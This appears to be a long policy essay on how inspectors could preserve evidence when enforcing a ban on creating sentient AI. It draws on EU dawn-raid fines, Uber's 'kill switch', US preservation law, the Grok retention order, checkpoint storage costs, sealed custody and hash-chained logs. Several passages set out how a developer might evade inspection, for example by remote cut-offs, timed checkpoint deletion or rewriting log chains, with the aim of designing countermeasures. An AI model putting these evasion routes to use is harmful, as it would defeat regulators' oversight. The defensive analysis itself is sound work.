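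JobTeam said the employee had acted in panic, and offered to help recover the emails. It denies that the inspectors warned it not to delete anything or told it clearly which employees they were interested in. The authority replied that JobTeam had raised no objection when it received a written account of the visit in May 2024. JobTeam's lawyer also argues that there was no obstruction, because the authority recovered the emails (Hansen, 2026, *Medarbejder slettede ‘i panik’ 5.000 e-mail under kontrolbesøg*). The authority considers the obstruction complete once the emails were deleted. It also couldn't restore all the folders the employee had filed them in, and compared the result to shredded paper taped back together.

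The authority took more than two years to reach this decision, and JobTeam faced a fine whose amount was still undecided. A log that the employee couldn't alter made the decision possible. But someone with full administrator rights over an AI developer's own servers might be able to delete both the files and the record of their deletion.

### Seals, copies and hashes

Inspections often last several days, so inspectors have to protect the evidence overnight. The Commission's inspectors can seal rooms, cupboards and records, and the company must make sure nobody breaks the seals. The inspectors record the condition of each seal when they remove it. A seal protects a filing cabinet well, but a seal on an office door wouldn't stop somebody from reaching the server inside over a network.

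The Commission's inspectors copy digital files. They can search phones, laptops, servers, backup tapes and cloud storage, as well as private devices found on the premises that staff use for work. They can't read everything. According to an account the OECD published in 2018, they select the employees, systems, file types and period that interest them, then usually search the data by keyword. They may keep a device until they have made what the Commission calls an authentic duplicate, which can include deleted files that they have recovered.

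Such a copy, known as a forensic image, is useful only if the inspectors can show later that they didn't alter it. They usually do this by computing a hash of the original and of the copy. One common type of hash is 256 bits long whatever the size of the file, and changing a single weight in a checkpoint would produce a completely different hash. If the company and the inspectors both write down the hash during the inspection, neither can replace the file afterwards without the other noticing.

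If the inspectors run out of time, they can take the unread data to Brussels in a sealed envelope and invite the company to watch them open it. The European Competition Network (ECN), made up of the Commission and the national authorities, said in 2013 that authorities continued most inspections at their own offices in this way. At the end, the company receives a copy of the files the inspectors selected and signs a list of them.

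At an AI developer, copying would be a much bigger job. A hundred full checkpoints of a trillion-parameter model come to 1,400 terabytes, which would take 31 hours to copy over a 100-gigabit link. The developer would also object to letting its most valuable files leave the building. Inspectors could instead hash the checkpoints and leave them in place. At two gigabytes a second, hashing one 14-terabyte checkpoint would take just under two hours. The inspectors could then return with better tests and confirm that the checkpoint hadn't changed. But a hash can't recreate a missing file, so they would still need an order against deletion or a copy held by somebody else.

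### Fines for obstruction

In March 2023 the Commission simultaneously inspected several companies in the fragrance industry, including International Flavors & Fragrances (IFF), an American maker of scents and flavourings. A senior employee at IFF's French subsidiary learned that they were a target of the inspection and deleted WhatsApp messages exchanged with a competitor. IFF then handed over the phone without mentioning the deletion.

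The inspectors discovered the deletion while examining the phone and recovered "most or possibly all" of the relevant messages, according to the Commission's *Summary of Commission Decision of 24 June 2024* (2024). IFF immediately admitted the deletion and helped to restore the messages. The Commission set the fine at 0.30% of IFF's turnover of €10.6 billion, then halved it to €15.9 million because IFF had cooperated. The legal maximum was 1% of turnover, or about €106 million.

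This maximum can make deleting evidence profitable. Suppose a company expects its messages to bring a fine of €200 million for price-fixing. If it could delete them beyond recovery, it would save €94 million even if it was certain to pay the maximum for obstruction. The Commission's *Questions and answers on the Commission's decision to fine IFF* (2024) says obstruction fines should be high enough that deleting evidence "does not pay off". The Commission has sometimes also increased the main fine because a company obstructed the inspection, but it can do so only if it still has enough evidence to prove the main case.

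A law against creating sentient AI would face the same problem if a developer were better off destroying a model than being caught with one. The maximum penalty for destroying evidence during an inspection would have to be at least as severe as the penalty for the violation.

The Commission has also fined companies for interfering with seals and accounts. In 2008 it fined the energy company E.ON €38 million over a broken seal, more than twice IFF's fine. The Commission doesn't have to show what, if anything, someone removed from behind a seal. This is useful when the missing evidence might have been the only proof that it existed. AI inspectors could treat an interrupted log or a disabled litigation hold the same way.

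In 2012, the Commission fined two Czech energy companies, Energetický a průmyslový holding and EP Investment Advisors, €2.5 million because someone accessed an email account that inspectors had blocked and incoming emails were diverted during the inspection (Clifford Chance, *Deleting compromising WhatsApp messages during an antitrust inspection*, 2024). Inspectors therefore can't assume that an account will stay blocked, or that blocking it will secure messages that arrive later.

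National authorities have dealt with many similar cases. Clifford Chance describes a Dutch fine of €1.89 million in 2019 for a company whose employees left WhatsApp groups and deleted conversations during an inspection, and Polish fines of €2.4 million in 2023 for deleted messages. In September 2026, Romania's competition authority announced a fine of about €1 million for Philips România after an employee uninstalled WhatsApp on hearing that inspectors had come, Zamfir (2026) reports in *Un angajat Philips România a dezinstalat WhatsApp de pe un dispozitiv*. Albalact, another company in Romania, was fined nearly €2 million for failing to give unannounced inspectors access to information. Craciun reports in *Bucharest Tribunal Definitively Upholds RON9.9M Fine Against Albalact Over Blocked Inspection* that a court has upheld that fine.

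Inspectors noticed the deletion in all of these cases, so the cases can't show how often someone succeeded. They do show that people delete evidence in the first hour of a visit despite the fines, and that amateurs often do it badly. An AI developer employs people who understand storage systems far better than the average sales manager does, and they may be harder to catch.

### Evidence on servers abroad

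Inspectors can often see files on a distant server from a desk in the office they are visiting. The Commission has long maintained that it may examine any data that staff can reach from inside the company, wherever the data are stored. Mondaq's *EU dawn raids* notes that the Commission's guidance later added cloud storage explicitly. A dispute with Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, is testing the limits of the Commission's position.

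In April 2024 the Commission inspected Nuctech's subsidiaries in Poland and the Netherlands. It was investigating foreign subsidies, using inspection powers similar to those it has in price-fixing cases. It asked for the mailboxes of several employees, and the subsidiaries replied that these were on their parent company's servers in China. The Commission then asked them to put a legal hold on the mailboxes, according to a court order published by BAILII, an online law library.

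Nuctech asked the EU courts to suspend the inspection decision and the requests for the mailboxes. Judges refused in August 2024 and again on appeal in March 2025. According to the law firm Freshfields, the General Court reasoned that the Commission can investigate conduct with substantial effects in the EU even if the data are held outside the EU, because companies could otherwise easily evade the rules.

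In the main case, which is harder, Nuctech's lawyers argued at an April 2026 hearing over whether 21 archived mailboxes in China were really "accessible" to the European subsidiaries. They say Chinese rules required official approval before anyone exported the data, according to VBB's *EU Foreign Subsidies Regulation (FSR)* (2026), a note by the firm that represents Nuctech. In May 2026 the Chinese government declared the Commission's demands unlawful and banned anyone from helping to carry them out. Simmons & Simmons' *FSR and Nuctech* (2026) reports that the court had not ruled by mid-June. China issued a similar ban in August over an EU investigation of the online retailer JD.com, according to China Daily's *EU cross-border probe unfair* (2026).

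A legal hold is less demanding than a handover because the files can stay in the country where they are. But a parent company abroad would have to apply it, and inspectors in Warsaw could not independently check that it had. If an AI developer kept its checkpoints in a country that forbade cooperation, inspectors could fine the local office, but they might wait years for the files, and staff could have deleted them on the first morning of the inspection.

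### How Uber cut off its offices

The closest precedent for an AI developer is probably the ride-hailing company Uber, because its offices also relied on data held elsewhere. As Uber expanded into many countries in the 2010s while avoiding local taxi rules, authorities raided several of its offices. The leaked Uber Files show that Uber used what staff called a "kill switch" to cut office computers off from its servers during raids in at least six countries, according to Fortune's *Uber used stealth tech to block scrutiny* (2022).

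During a raid in Amsterdam in April 2015, Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, wrote, "Please hit the kill switch ASAP", according to ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists that worked on the leaked Uber documents. The order came from San Francisco. An assistant's screen in Amsterdam went blank twenty minutes after the raid, according to *‘Hit the kill switch’*, a Washington Post report reposted by Stare Into The Lights My Pretties.

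Two raids on Uber in 2015 show how much the first minutes matter. In Brussels, police stopped staff from communicating with headquarters, and one of Uber's lawyers later told executives that there had been no opportunity to use the kill switch. In Paris four days later, Uber was better prepared, and screens went black soon after the raid began, according to Business Reporter's *Uber uses kill switch during raids to protect data*. Both raids surprised the local staff, but only the Brussels police stopped them from alerting the people who could cut the connection.

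ITPro's *Uber 'kill switch' blocked authorities from IT systems* quotes Uber as saying the software "should never have been used to thwart legitimate regulatory action". Kalanick's spokesperson denied that Uber had used it to obstruct justice and pointed out that nobody had ever charged Kalanick with that. The tool was fairly ordinary. The Sun Journal, reprinting the Washington Post's reporting, describes it as software for managing a company's network. Companies have good reasons to lock stolen laptops remotely, so banning such tools at AI developers would weaken those developers' security.

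The switch cut off access but didn't destroy the data. In at least one case, Uber later handed over records that the authorities couldn't get at first, the Sun Journal adds, citing Bloomberg News. An AI developer could do more harm if it cut off the office where the inspectors were, because staff elsewhere could then take their time altering or deleting files while the inspectors saw only blank screens.

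Seizing the office computers would do little to prevent this. A laptop might contain useful messages and some code, but a 2-terabyte model would normally stay in the data centre. The police in Brussels were right to keep staff away from the people who ran the servers, though this wouldn't have worked if someone outside the building had heard about the raid.

### What a freeze at an AI developer needs

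Inspectors would need someone with administrator access to stop deletions within minutes of their arrival, and they should know beforehand who that person is. A licence could require the developer to name several administrators who can be reached at any hour, much as a fertility clinic has a named Person Responsible. It could also require the developer to rehearse the freeze with them. These administrators might be loyal to the developer, so inspectors should bring a specialist who can watch what they do.

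An emergency account could let inspectors suspend deletions and key changes without letting them read or copy files. This would limit the damage if a criminal impersonated an inspector or stole the account's password, since a developer's model weights could be worth a great deal to a thief.

An order to suspend all deletion would quickly cause storage problems. A training run that saved a 14-terabyte checkpoint every hour would fill another 336 terabytes a day. Pausing the run would prevent this but leave expensive chips idle. A more practical order would preserve everything that existed when the inspectors arrived and let the training software delete newer checkpoints, except for a few that the inspectors selected.

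Where a developer rents its computers, the inspectors would also need an order that binds the cloud provider. They could serve it before the visit and require the provider to keep it secret. The provider could then copy the files on Monday night, for example, and the developer would not learn of the inspection until Tuesday morning. An office visit alone cannot secure the files before the developer knows about the inspection.

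The order would have to cover the encryption keys as well as the files, or the developer could make the provider's copies useless. If the developer held the only keys, the inspectors would need its help to read anything. The provider would also have to be within the law's jurisdiction. If the developer owned its data centres, there would be no outside provider to serve with the order, so the inspectors would have to send a team to each data centre.

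Inspectors would have to act at all of these places at once. The Commission does this in cartel cases so that one company can't warn the others. Cuatrecasas' *European Commission fines IF&F for obstructing inspection* (2024) describes one example, the simultaneous fragrance inspections in 2023. At an AI developer, the warning would travel between offices of the same company. Suppose ten administrators in different cities can each delete the forbidden model, and inspectors have a 95% chance of stopping any one of them in time. If these chances are independent, the chance of stopping all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Inspectors would do better to change the permissions in the storage system itself, which would stop all ten at once.

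Even then, a freeze protects only the files that exist when it takes effect. An order to preserve the remaining files would pose no threat to a developer that had finished with a forbidden model and deleted it a month earlier.

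## Duties to keep evidence before a visit

Deleting a model before inspectors arrive is a breach only if a duty to preserve it already applies. Such a duty can start when a record is created, when its holder can reasonably expect an investigation or lawsuit, or when an authority orders the holder to keep it.

| Preservation duty | What it covers | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Standing retention | Records that the law lists | After a fixed period, often several years |
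| Duty to keep foreseeable evidence | Anything likely to be relevant to the dispute | When the dispute is over |
| Preservation order | Whatever the order describes | On the date in the order, or when the investigation closes |

Suppose a developer saves a checkpoint in January and deletes it in March. A former employee complains to the regulator in May, and the regulator orders the developer to keep its files in June. The March deletion would have been unlawful only if the developer was under a standing duty to keep the checkpoint or already had reason to expect an investigation.

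### Lost files in American courts

In US federal civil cases, judges have created a duty to keep relevant evidence once a lawsuit is pending or reasonably foreseeable. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, in force in its present form since December 2015, governs what a judge may do when a party has lost electronic files it should have kept. The rule creates no duty of its own, as the Federal Judicial Center's *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2015) notes.

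A judge must first find that the party should have kept the files, that it failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and that nobody can restore or replace them. If the loss harmed the other side, the judge can order measures to repair that harm, such as treating a disputed fact as established or letting the jury hear about the missing files.

The judge can go further only if the party meant to deprive the other side of the evidence. The judge can then dismiss the party's claim, enter a default judgment against the party, or tell the jury that it may or must assume the files were unfavourable (an adverse inference). The other side doesn't have to prove that the loss harmed it.

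The Judicature article *Rule 37(e)* (2015) explains what counts as reasonable steps to preserve evidence. The steps need not be perfect, and a company that loses a server in a flood may escape blame if it took sensible precautions. But judges expect more of a party with experience in litigation. In a Nevada case shortly before the new rule took effect, a supermarket lost video evidence about a customer's fall and argued that employees don't always follow policies in an imperfect world. The judge rejected this argument because the supermarket had known within ten days that the customer had hired a lawyer.

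A party can also be responsible for files that somebody else stores. Courts have penalised a party that stopped paying its storage company, which then deleted the data. An AI developer that expected an investigation would therefore be unwise to let its cloud subscription lapse.

Rule 37(e)'s penalties don't apply if someone deliberately deletes emails but the other side gets copies elsewhere, because the emails then aren't lost, although judges have other powers to punish misconduct. Denmark's competition authority treated JobTeam's deletion of emails as punishable even though it had recovered them. The Danish approach would suit AI inspectors better, because a developer that risked no penalty for a failed deletion would have little reason not to try.

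Deleting evidence can also be a crime. Section 1519 of title 18 of the US Code, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron accounting scandal, covers anyone who knowingly destroys, alters or falsifies a record to obstruct a federal investigation. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison. The law applies even if the investigation has not begun, as long as the person acted in contemplation of one.

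If a federal agency enforced a ban on sentient AI, an engineer who deleted a checkpoint for fear that the agency would ask about it could commit this crime weeks before an inspector arrived. Deleting the same file to free up space would not be this crime. Prosecutors would therefore have to prove the engineer's purpose beyond reasonable doubt, which might be difficult without a message or witness to show it.

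Both American rules work poorly against a violation that nobody yet suspects. If a developer secretly trained a forbidden model and deleted its old files before anyone complained, it could say that it had not foreseen a lawsuit. The regulator might reply that a developer that knows it has broken the law can expect an investigation, but the regulator would first need evidence of the breach to make that argument.

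### The order to keep Grok's records

Some authorities can order a company to keep its files, whether or not the company foresees an investigation. In January 2026 the European Commission ordered the social media platform X to keep all internal documents and data relating to Grok, its built-in AI chatbot, until the end of the year. Users had been getting Grok to produce sexualised images of real people, including children. The order extended an earlier one on X's algorithms and the spread of illegal content, according to GDN Online's *EU Commission has ordered X to retain all Grok documents*.

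The European Commission had not yet opened an investigation into Grok when it ordered X to keep all documents relating to it. The Brussels Times' *European Commission orders X to retain all documents relating to Grok* describes the order as a preventive measure to make sure the Commission could get the documents if it needed them. Gazette.ie's *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU* reports that the formal investigation followed later in January.

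Under Article 72 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission may require a very large platform to keep all documents the Commission considers necessary to assess whether the platform is complying with the Act. The article doesn't require the Commission to suspect a breach first. Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)* reproduces the text.

An order can also cover records that don't exist yet. In January 2025 the Commission told X to keep documents about future changes to the algorithms that choose what users see, according to EU Reporter. The order was to run from 17 January to 31 December, unless the investigation ended sooner. An AI regulator could likewise require a developer to keep every checkpoint from an upcoming training run.

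The Grok order has a fixed end date, which would be a weakness in an order to an AI developer. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, was still waiting for the outcome of the investigation on 3 December, four weeks before the order was due to expire. Unless the Commission extends it, the order will stop protecting the files while they may still be needed. An order that lasted until the case and any appeals were over would avoid this.

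The penalty for ignoring a retention order is also low. The Digital Services Act caps it at 1% of worldwide annual turnover, compared with 6% for breaking the Act's main rules. A company might therefore pay less for destroying evidence than for the violation the evidence would have proved, as with the EU's fines for deleting evidence during competition raids.

X's case also shows that a retention order can't preserve records a company never made. The Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok as a risk, so those reports contained no assessment of Grok to preserve. A law on sentient AI would need to require developers to create certain records as well as keep them, such as a signed description of each large training run before it began.

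### What AI law already requires developers to keep

The EU's AI Act sets standing duties to keep evidence, but they mostly concern finished products. A company that supplies a high-risk AI system, such as software for screening job applicants, must keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market and the system's automatic logs for at least six months. For a large company, the maximum fine for breaking these rules is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

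These duties don't apply yet. The EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which came into force on 27 July 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide on euaiact.com, the high-risk rules now start on 2 December 2027 for systems in eight listed areas of use, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Even then, the logs will record what a system does in use, not how it was trained.

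Developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, have separate duties. Many follow a voluntary code of practice that the EU published in July 2025 to help them comply. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) is an unofficial copy. Developers who sign up must document each model, protect the documentation from unintended alterations, and keep old versions of it until ten years after the model goes on the market.

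Providers of the most advanced models must keep reports of serious incidents for at least five years and detailed records of how they managed safety risks for at least ten years, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

None of these rules appears to require a developer to keep intermediate checkpoints. The code treats deletion as a normal end for a model. One commitment, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, requires developers to protect a model against theft until they have either published its weights or "securely deleted" them. An inspector might learn from the documentation how large a deleted model was and how much computing the developer used, but couldn't test the model.

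The AI Act also generally does not cover research and development before a system or model reaches the market. A developer that trained a forbidden model, studied it for a month and erased it would probably have no standing duty under the Act to keep anything about it.

The 2026 amendments gave the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises AI, the power to order companies to keep evidence. Under ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office*, the Office can require an operator to retain all "data and documents" it considers necessary to assess compliance. The Digital Services Act's equivalent power mentions only documents. The wider wording is useful because it clearly covers a model checkpoint, which a company might otherwise argue is 14 terabytes of numbers and not a document.

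The power applies only within the AI Office's own area of supervision. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a* shows that the Office has all the powers of a national market regulator there. The Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover while a breach continues. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion a year, the maximum is about €1.4 million a day. These penalties can push a company to hand over files, but they can't recover deleted ones.

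American states have asked for less. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have made large developers keep their safety protocols and test records for as long as a model was in use, plus five years. The records had to be detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, but developers didn't have to keep checkpoints either, so outsiders couldn't repeat a test if the model had been deleted. The governor signed the bill that December after agreeing amendments, so the final duties may differ.

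US federal agencies have a broader duty, although it covers only the government's own use of AI. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (August 2026) explained how agencies should decide which inputs, outputs, software and audit trails count as official records. A licence for AI developers could include a similar list and add training records, such as the code version, the settings, the account that started the run and a selection of checkpoints.

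The licence would also have to set a retention period longer than the usual gap between inspections, so that the records still exist when inspectors arrive.

### Poor records without a broken rule

In the United States, a company can keep very poor records of its AI without breaking any general rule, but prosecutors may now consider those records. On 3 December 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance on how prosecutors should judge the compliance programmes of companies that develop, deploy or use AI, which the US government now officially calls "Super Intelligence".

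In his memorandum, Attorney General Todd Blanche tells prosecutors to consider whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what people instructed, decided and did, and of what the AI did. According to Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*, prosecutors should also consider whether a company's choice of zero data retention was reasonable. Under this arrangement, the model's supplier doesn't store customers' prompts or the model's answers, with some exceptions.

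Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, reported that the memorandum "creates no new legal obligations" and does not prescribe how to keep records. If prosecutors later investigate a company, they may give it some credit for good records when they decide how seriously it tried to obey the law. This gives companies a reason to keep evidence of conduct that is already an offence, but creating a sentient AI is not a federal offence.

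Companies can lose records by leaving their software on its default settings. Microsoft's Entra service controls who can sign in to a company's systems. It keeps sign-in and audit logs for seven days on the free plan and 30 days on paid plans, unless the company stores them elsewhere, according to Robinson (2026), in *Microsoft spotlights agent identity preview in a week of government scrutiny*.

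If an engineer signed in on 1 March to start a forbidden training run and inspectors arrived on 15 April, the free plan's logs would go back only to 8 April and the paid plan's to 16 March. Neither would include the sign-in, even though nobody had deleted anything. Companies limit log retention to save money and protect employees' privacy, so an inspector couldn't treat the gap as suspicious.

Before 2015, American judges generally couldn't penalise a party for losing data through the routine, good-faith operation of its computers, according to the National Law Review. They now consider whether the party took reasonable steps to preserve the data. Once a company can foresee a lawsuit, those steps will usually include switching off automatic deletion. Until then, it can lawfully let its logs be deleted every week, so an inspectorate would need companies to have a standing duty to keep them.

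### When OpenAI had to keep deleted chats

Keeping more evidence can mean keeping other people's private information. In December 2023 The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for allegedly using its articles without permission to train AI models. The Times and other news organisations wanted to search ChatGPT's answers for copied articles, but OpenAI normally removed chats from its systems within 30 days after a user deleted them.

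On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output data it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had asked it to delete. The order didn't cover ChatGPT Enterprise customers or developers whose contracts provided for zero data retention.

The news organisations argued that the deleted chats might be unusually relevant, because somebody who used ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall might well delete the conversation afterwards. A sample of the surviving chats could therefore understate the copying, and nobody could check this against chats OpenAI had already erased.

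OpenAI replied that this was speculation. It said the order conflicted with privacy laws, would take a lot of engineering work, and forced the company to break its promises to hundreds of millions of people who had nothing to do with the case. People tell chatbots about their health, marriages and legal troubles. Some users tried to intervene, and one compared the order to mass surveillance. Wang refused to let them, and in June District Judge Sidney Stein let the order stand.

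OpenAI put the chats in a separate store that only a small legal and security team could open. The two sides later agreed to end OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats, and Wang approved the agreement in October. The duty ended on 26 September 2025, after about four and a half months. OpenAI still had to keep the chats it had already saved under the order, and data from certain accounts that the Times had identified.

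Both sides had a point, but the order was broad because nobody could tell in advance which chats mattered. A regulator enforcing a ban on sentient AI could write a narrower order, since it would mainly want code, checkpoints and training records, which contain less private information than a year of private conversations. Staff messages would be harder to handle, because an inspector might need them to show what researchers knew, but they would also contain gossip and sick notes. They could be kept in something like OpenAI's restricted store, where the company keeps everything for a limited period but nobody reads it without permission.

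### What it costs to keep checkpoints

A developer might object that it can't afford to keep its checkpoints. In 2025 Amazon's US list prices were a little over $20 per terabyte per month for storage that customers can read immediately, and about $1 for its slowest archive, which can take a day or two to return a file. The table applies prices of $20 and $1 to the trillion-parameter model in the earlier example.

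| What the developer keeps | Size | Ordinary storage, per year | Slow archive, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 copies of the weights alone | 200 terabytes | $48,000 | $2,400 |
| 100 full checkpoints | 1,400 terabytes | $336,000 | $16,800 |
| Every hourly checkpoint from a 60-day run | 20,160 terabytes | $4.8 million | $242,000 |

For comparison, a run that used 10,000 chips for 60 days would take 14.4 million chip-hours and, at $2 per chip-hour, cost about $29 million. Keeping 100 full checkpoints in ordinary storage for a year would add a little over 1% to that, and keeping them in the slow archive would add less than 0.1%. Even if storage prices doubled, or the law required a second copy in another building, storage would be a small part of the budget.

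Keeping every hourly checkpoint in ordinary storage would add about 17%, so a law would probably let developers keep only some of them. It shouldn't let developers choose which ones. If a developer knew that it had to keep only the noon checkpoint each day, it could train a forbidden feature into the model after noon and remove it before noon the next day.

A random choice would be harder to evade. The developer could hold each day's 24 checkpoints until midnight, when the regulator would supply a random number to select two for permanent storage. Over 60 days, the developer would keep 120. If 12 of one day's 24 checkpoints had the forbidden feature, the chance of keeping at least one of them would be 76%. The developer would need only 336 terabytes of extra storage to hold the checkpoints until the draw.

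This assumes that the developer hands over every checkpoint honestly, but a dishonest developer could substitute a harmless file before midnight. Inspectors could test the model with the weights alone, but they would need the full checkpoints to check for a substitution by re-running part of the training.

Some companies already keep finished models voluntarily. In November 2025 Anthropic promised, partly out of concern for the models' possible welfare, to preserve the weights of all the models it had publicly released, and of any it later used significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. The promise doesn't cover intermediate checkpoints or an experimental model that a few researchers tried for a week, and those are where an inspector would be most likely to find a breach.

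### Keeping a model that the law forbids

Keeping the evidence of most offences, such as an embezzler's ledger, doesn't continue the offence. But the best evidence that a developer created a sentient AI would be the model's weights, and anyone who kept them could run the model again. A law that ordered developers to destroy forbidden models at once would therefore destroy the evidence too, while one that ordered them to keep everything would leave the models with the people who had broken the ban.

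The law could accept evidence about the model in place of the model itself. Inspectors might test the model, record the results with the code and logs, and then have the model erased. This would remove the danger, but nobody could repeat the tests if the developer disputed them in court. Erasure would also be permanent, and no available test can establish whether an AI is sentient. If a better test were developed later, it could not be used on the erased model.

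US law on child sexual abuse images deals with a similar conflict. Possessing the images is a crime, but an online service that reports them to the national clearinghouse must preserve the reported material for a year so that the police can use it. The service must store the material securely and limit which employees can see it.

Under sealed custody, a similar arrangement for AI, the developer might encrypt the checkpoint and delete its other copies while an inspector watches. Each side would record the hash of the encrypted file. An independent custodian would then store the file on drives with no network connection, and nobody could run the model without a court's permission. After the case and any appeals ended, the court would decide whether to destroy the file or keep it for research.

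Nobody should hold the whole encryption key. A standard technique can split it into three shares, one each for the developer, the regulator and the court, so that any two can rebuild it. No holder could then open the file alone, and the evidence would survive the loss of one share. If each share had an independent 5% chance of being lost over ten years, the chance of losing the evidence would be about 0.7%, compared with 5% with a single key and 14% if opening the file required all three shares.

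Two of the holders could still collude, and a developer might have made a secret copy before the sealing. A store of confiscated models would also attract thieves and foreign intelligence services, so the custodian would need better security than some of the developers the models came from. Dividing the models among several custodians would prevent a single theft from exposing all of them.

The ethical case for sealing is that, on most theories that allow AI to be conscious at all, a model could have experiences only while it was running, not while it was stored. Sealed custody would therefore avoid the suffering that worries Metzinger, who proposed the global moratorium, for as long as the seal held.

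Testing the model would break that protection, because an expert who ran it to find out whether it could suffer might make it suffer. A court could limit how long the tests last and forbid tests designed to cause distress. It could also require evaluators to start with methods that only examine the weights, although these might not be enough.

People who think a sentient model would have an interest in continuing to exist might want it kept sealed indefinitely rather than destroyed when the case ends. Others might worry that keeping the models indefinitely would tempt someone to use them someday. The law could postpone the choice, since deletion is permanent and keeping one 14-terabyte checkpoint in a slow archive costs less than $200 a year, not counting the cost of guarding it.

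### When a missing record counts against a developer

If the law requires a developer to keep certain checkpoints and inspectors find one missing, they could fine the developer for that alone. It is harder to say whether they could also conclude that the missing checkpoint contained a forbidden model. American courts disagreed about a similar problem for years.

Before 2015, several federal appeals courts allowed a jury to draw an adverse inference against a party that had lost evidence through negligence alone. One argument for this is that the careless party created the uncertainty, so it should bear the consequences. Another is that once a file is gone, the other side may be unable to prove that somebody destroyed it deliberately. If only proven intent counted, a developer that lost a file and had a good excuse might do better than one that kept it.

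The objection is that this punishes accidents. A backup might fail, or an engineer might type the wrong folder name into a clean-up program. The committee behind the 2015 rule also reasoned that information lost through carelessness might have helped either side, so its loss doesn't suggest that it was damaging. Deliberate destruction is more suggestive because people usually have a reason for it. According to *Amended Rule 37(e)* (2017), the chair of the drafting subcommittee hoped the rule would encourage reasonable steps to preserve evidence, repair any harm and deter deliberate loss.

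The older approach still applies to physical evidence. *Rule 37(e)* gives the example of a man who sued General Motors over a car and failed to preserve it, perhaps only through negligence. An appeals court upheld the dismissal of his claim because the company could no longer examine the car to defend itself. Deleting an AI model could leave a regulator equally unable to examine the evidence, but under the federal rule for electronic files, a judge could not dismiss a case or order an adverse inference without finding intent.

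How much a missing record proves depends on how often honest developers lose theirs. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 developers have built a forbidden model, and 40 of them no longer have the records the law required. If 4% of the 950 honest developers have lost theirs by accident, another 38 developers have missing records. The chance that a developer with missing records had broken the ban would then be 40 in 78, or about 51%.

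| Honest developers who lose the records | Chance that a developer with missing records broke the ban |
|---|---|
| 20% | 17% |
| 4% | 51% |
| 1% | 81% |
| 0.16% | 96% |

The last row assumes that the law requires two copies, each with an independent 4% chance of being lost. In practice one faulty program might erase both, so the real improvement would be smaller. Still, requiring spare copies and regular backup checks would make accidental loss rarer, so a regulator could fairly draw a stronger conclusion from a gap. If the regulator let developers use logs that expired after a week, nearly all of them would have gaps, and a missing log would prove almost nothing.

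A law on sentient AI could therefore set a separate penalty for losing a required record. The developer would face a fixed fine or extra inspections whatever the reason for the loss, much like the European Commission's fines for broken seals. The fine could be lower if the developer reported the loss promptly and had working backups. The regulator could also refuse to certify that the period covered by the record was free of violations, without deciding whether the developer had done anything wrong.

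A court could presume that the missing model was forbidden only if it found that the developer had meant to hide it. Ignoring a retention duty wouldn't prove that intent by itself, but *Rule 37(e)* notes that in American cases it can support an inference of intent if the party knew about the duty and usually obeyed it. For example, a court might infer intent if a developer had kept 119 of its 120 selected checkpoints, particularly if the missing one disappeared the day after an employee complained.

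## Audit trails that reveal altered or missing records

A developer that must keep its training records could still edit them, so inspectors need a way to tell whether a log is what the computer originally wrote. The employee at JobTeam couldn't alter the email log, but an AI developer's administrators might be able to alter its logs. Cryptography can expose such changes with little effort, as long as somebody outside the company holds a few short hashes.

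### Chaining the entries of a log

In a hash chain, the computer calculates a hash for each new log entry from the entry itself and the hash of the entry before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), e(i))

Here e(i) is the i-th entry, h(i) is its hash and H is the hash function. Each hash depends on the one before, so changing an entry changes its own hash and every later one.

Real hash functions take too long to work out by hand, but a toy version shows the effect. It multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the number in the new entry, divides by 997 and keeps the remainder. The chain starts from a hash of 100. A developer logs how many chips it used for training each day, then changes Tuesday's entry from 960 to 200 to hide a large run.

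| Day | Original entry | Original hash | Entry after the change | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 200 chips | 309 | 200 chips | 309 |
| Tuesday | 960 chips | 569 | 200 chips | 806 |
| Wednesday | 200 chips | 890 | 200 chips | 261 |
| Thursday | 200 chips | 871 | 200 chips | 315 |

The developer altered only Tuesday's entry, but the last three hashes all change. If the developer left the old hashes in place, an inspector who recalculated Tuesday's hash would get 806 instead of the recorded 569.

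The toy function has only 997 possible results, so another entry with the same hash is easy to find (1,957 chips on Tuesday would also give 569). SHA-256, a widely used hash function, has about 10⁷⁷ possible results, and nobody has published a practical way to find two files with the same hash.

### Lodging the latest hash with an outsider

A hash chain doesn't stop a log's owner from altering it undetected. The last two columns of the table form a valid chain, so a developer that recalculated every hash after changing the entry would have a log with no internal errors. An ordinary computer can recalculate a million hashes in seconds, so the developer could finish after inspectors arrive at the building but before they reach the log.

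The developer must therefore send its latest hash at fixed intervals to somebody it doesn't control, such as the regulator. If the regulator received 871 on Thursday night, the developer can't later present a chain that ends in 315. The regulator doesn't need to see the log. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes long, so even one every minute would total only about 17 megabytes a year.

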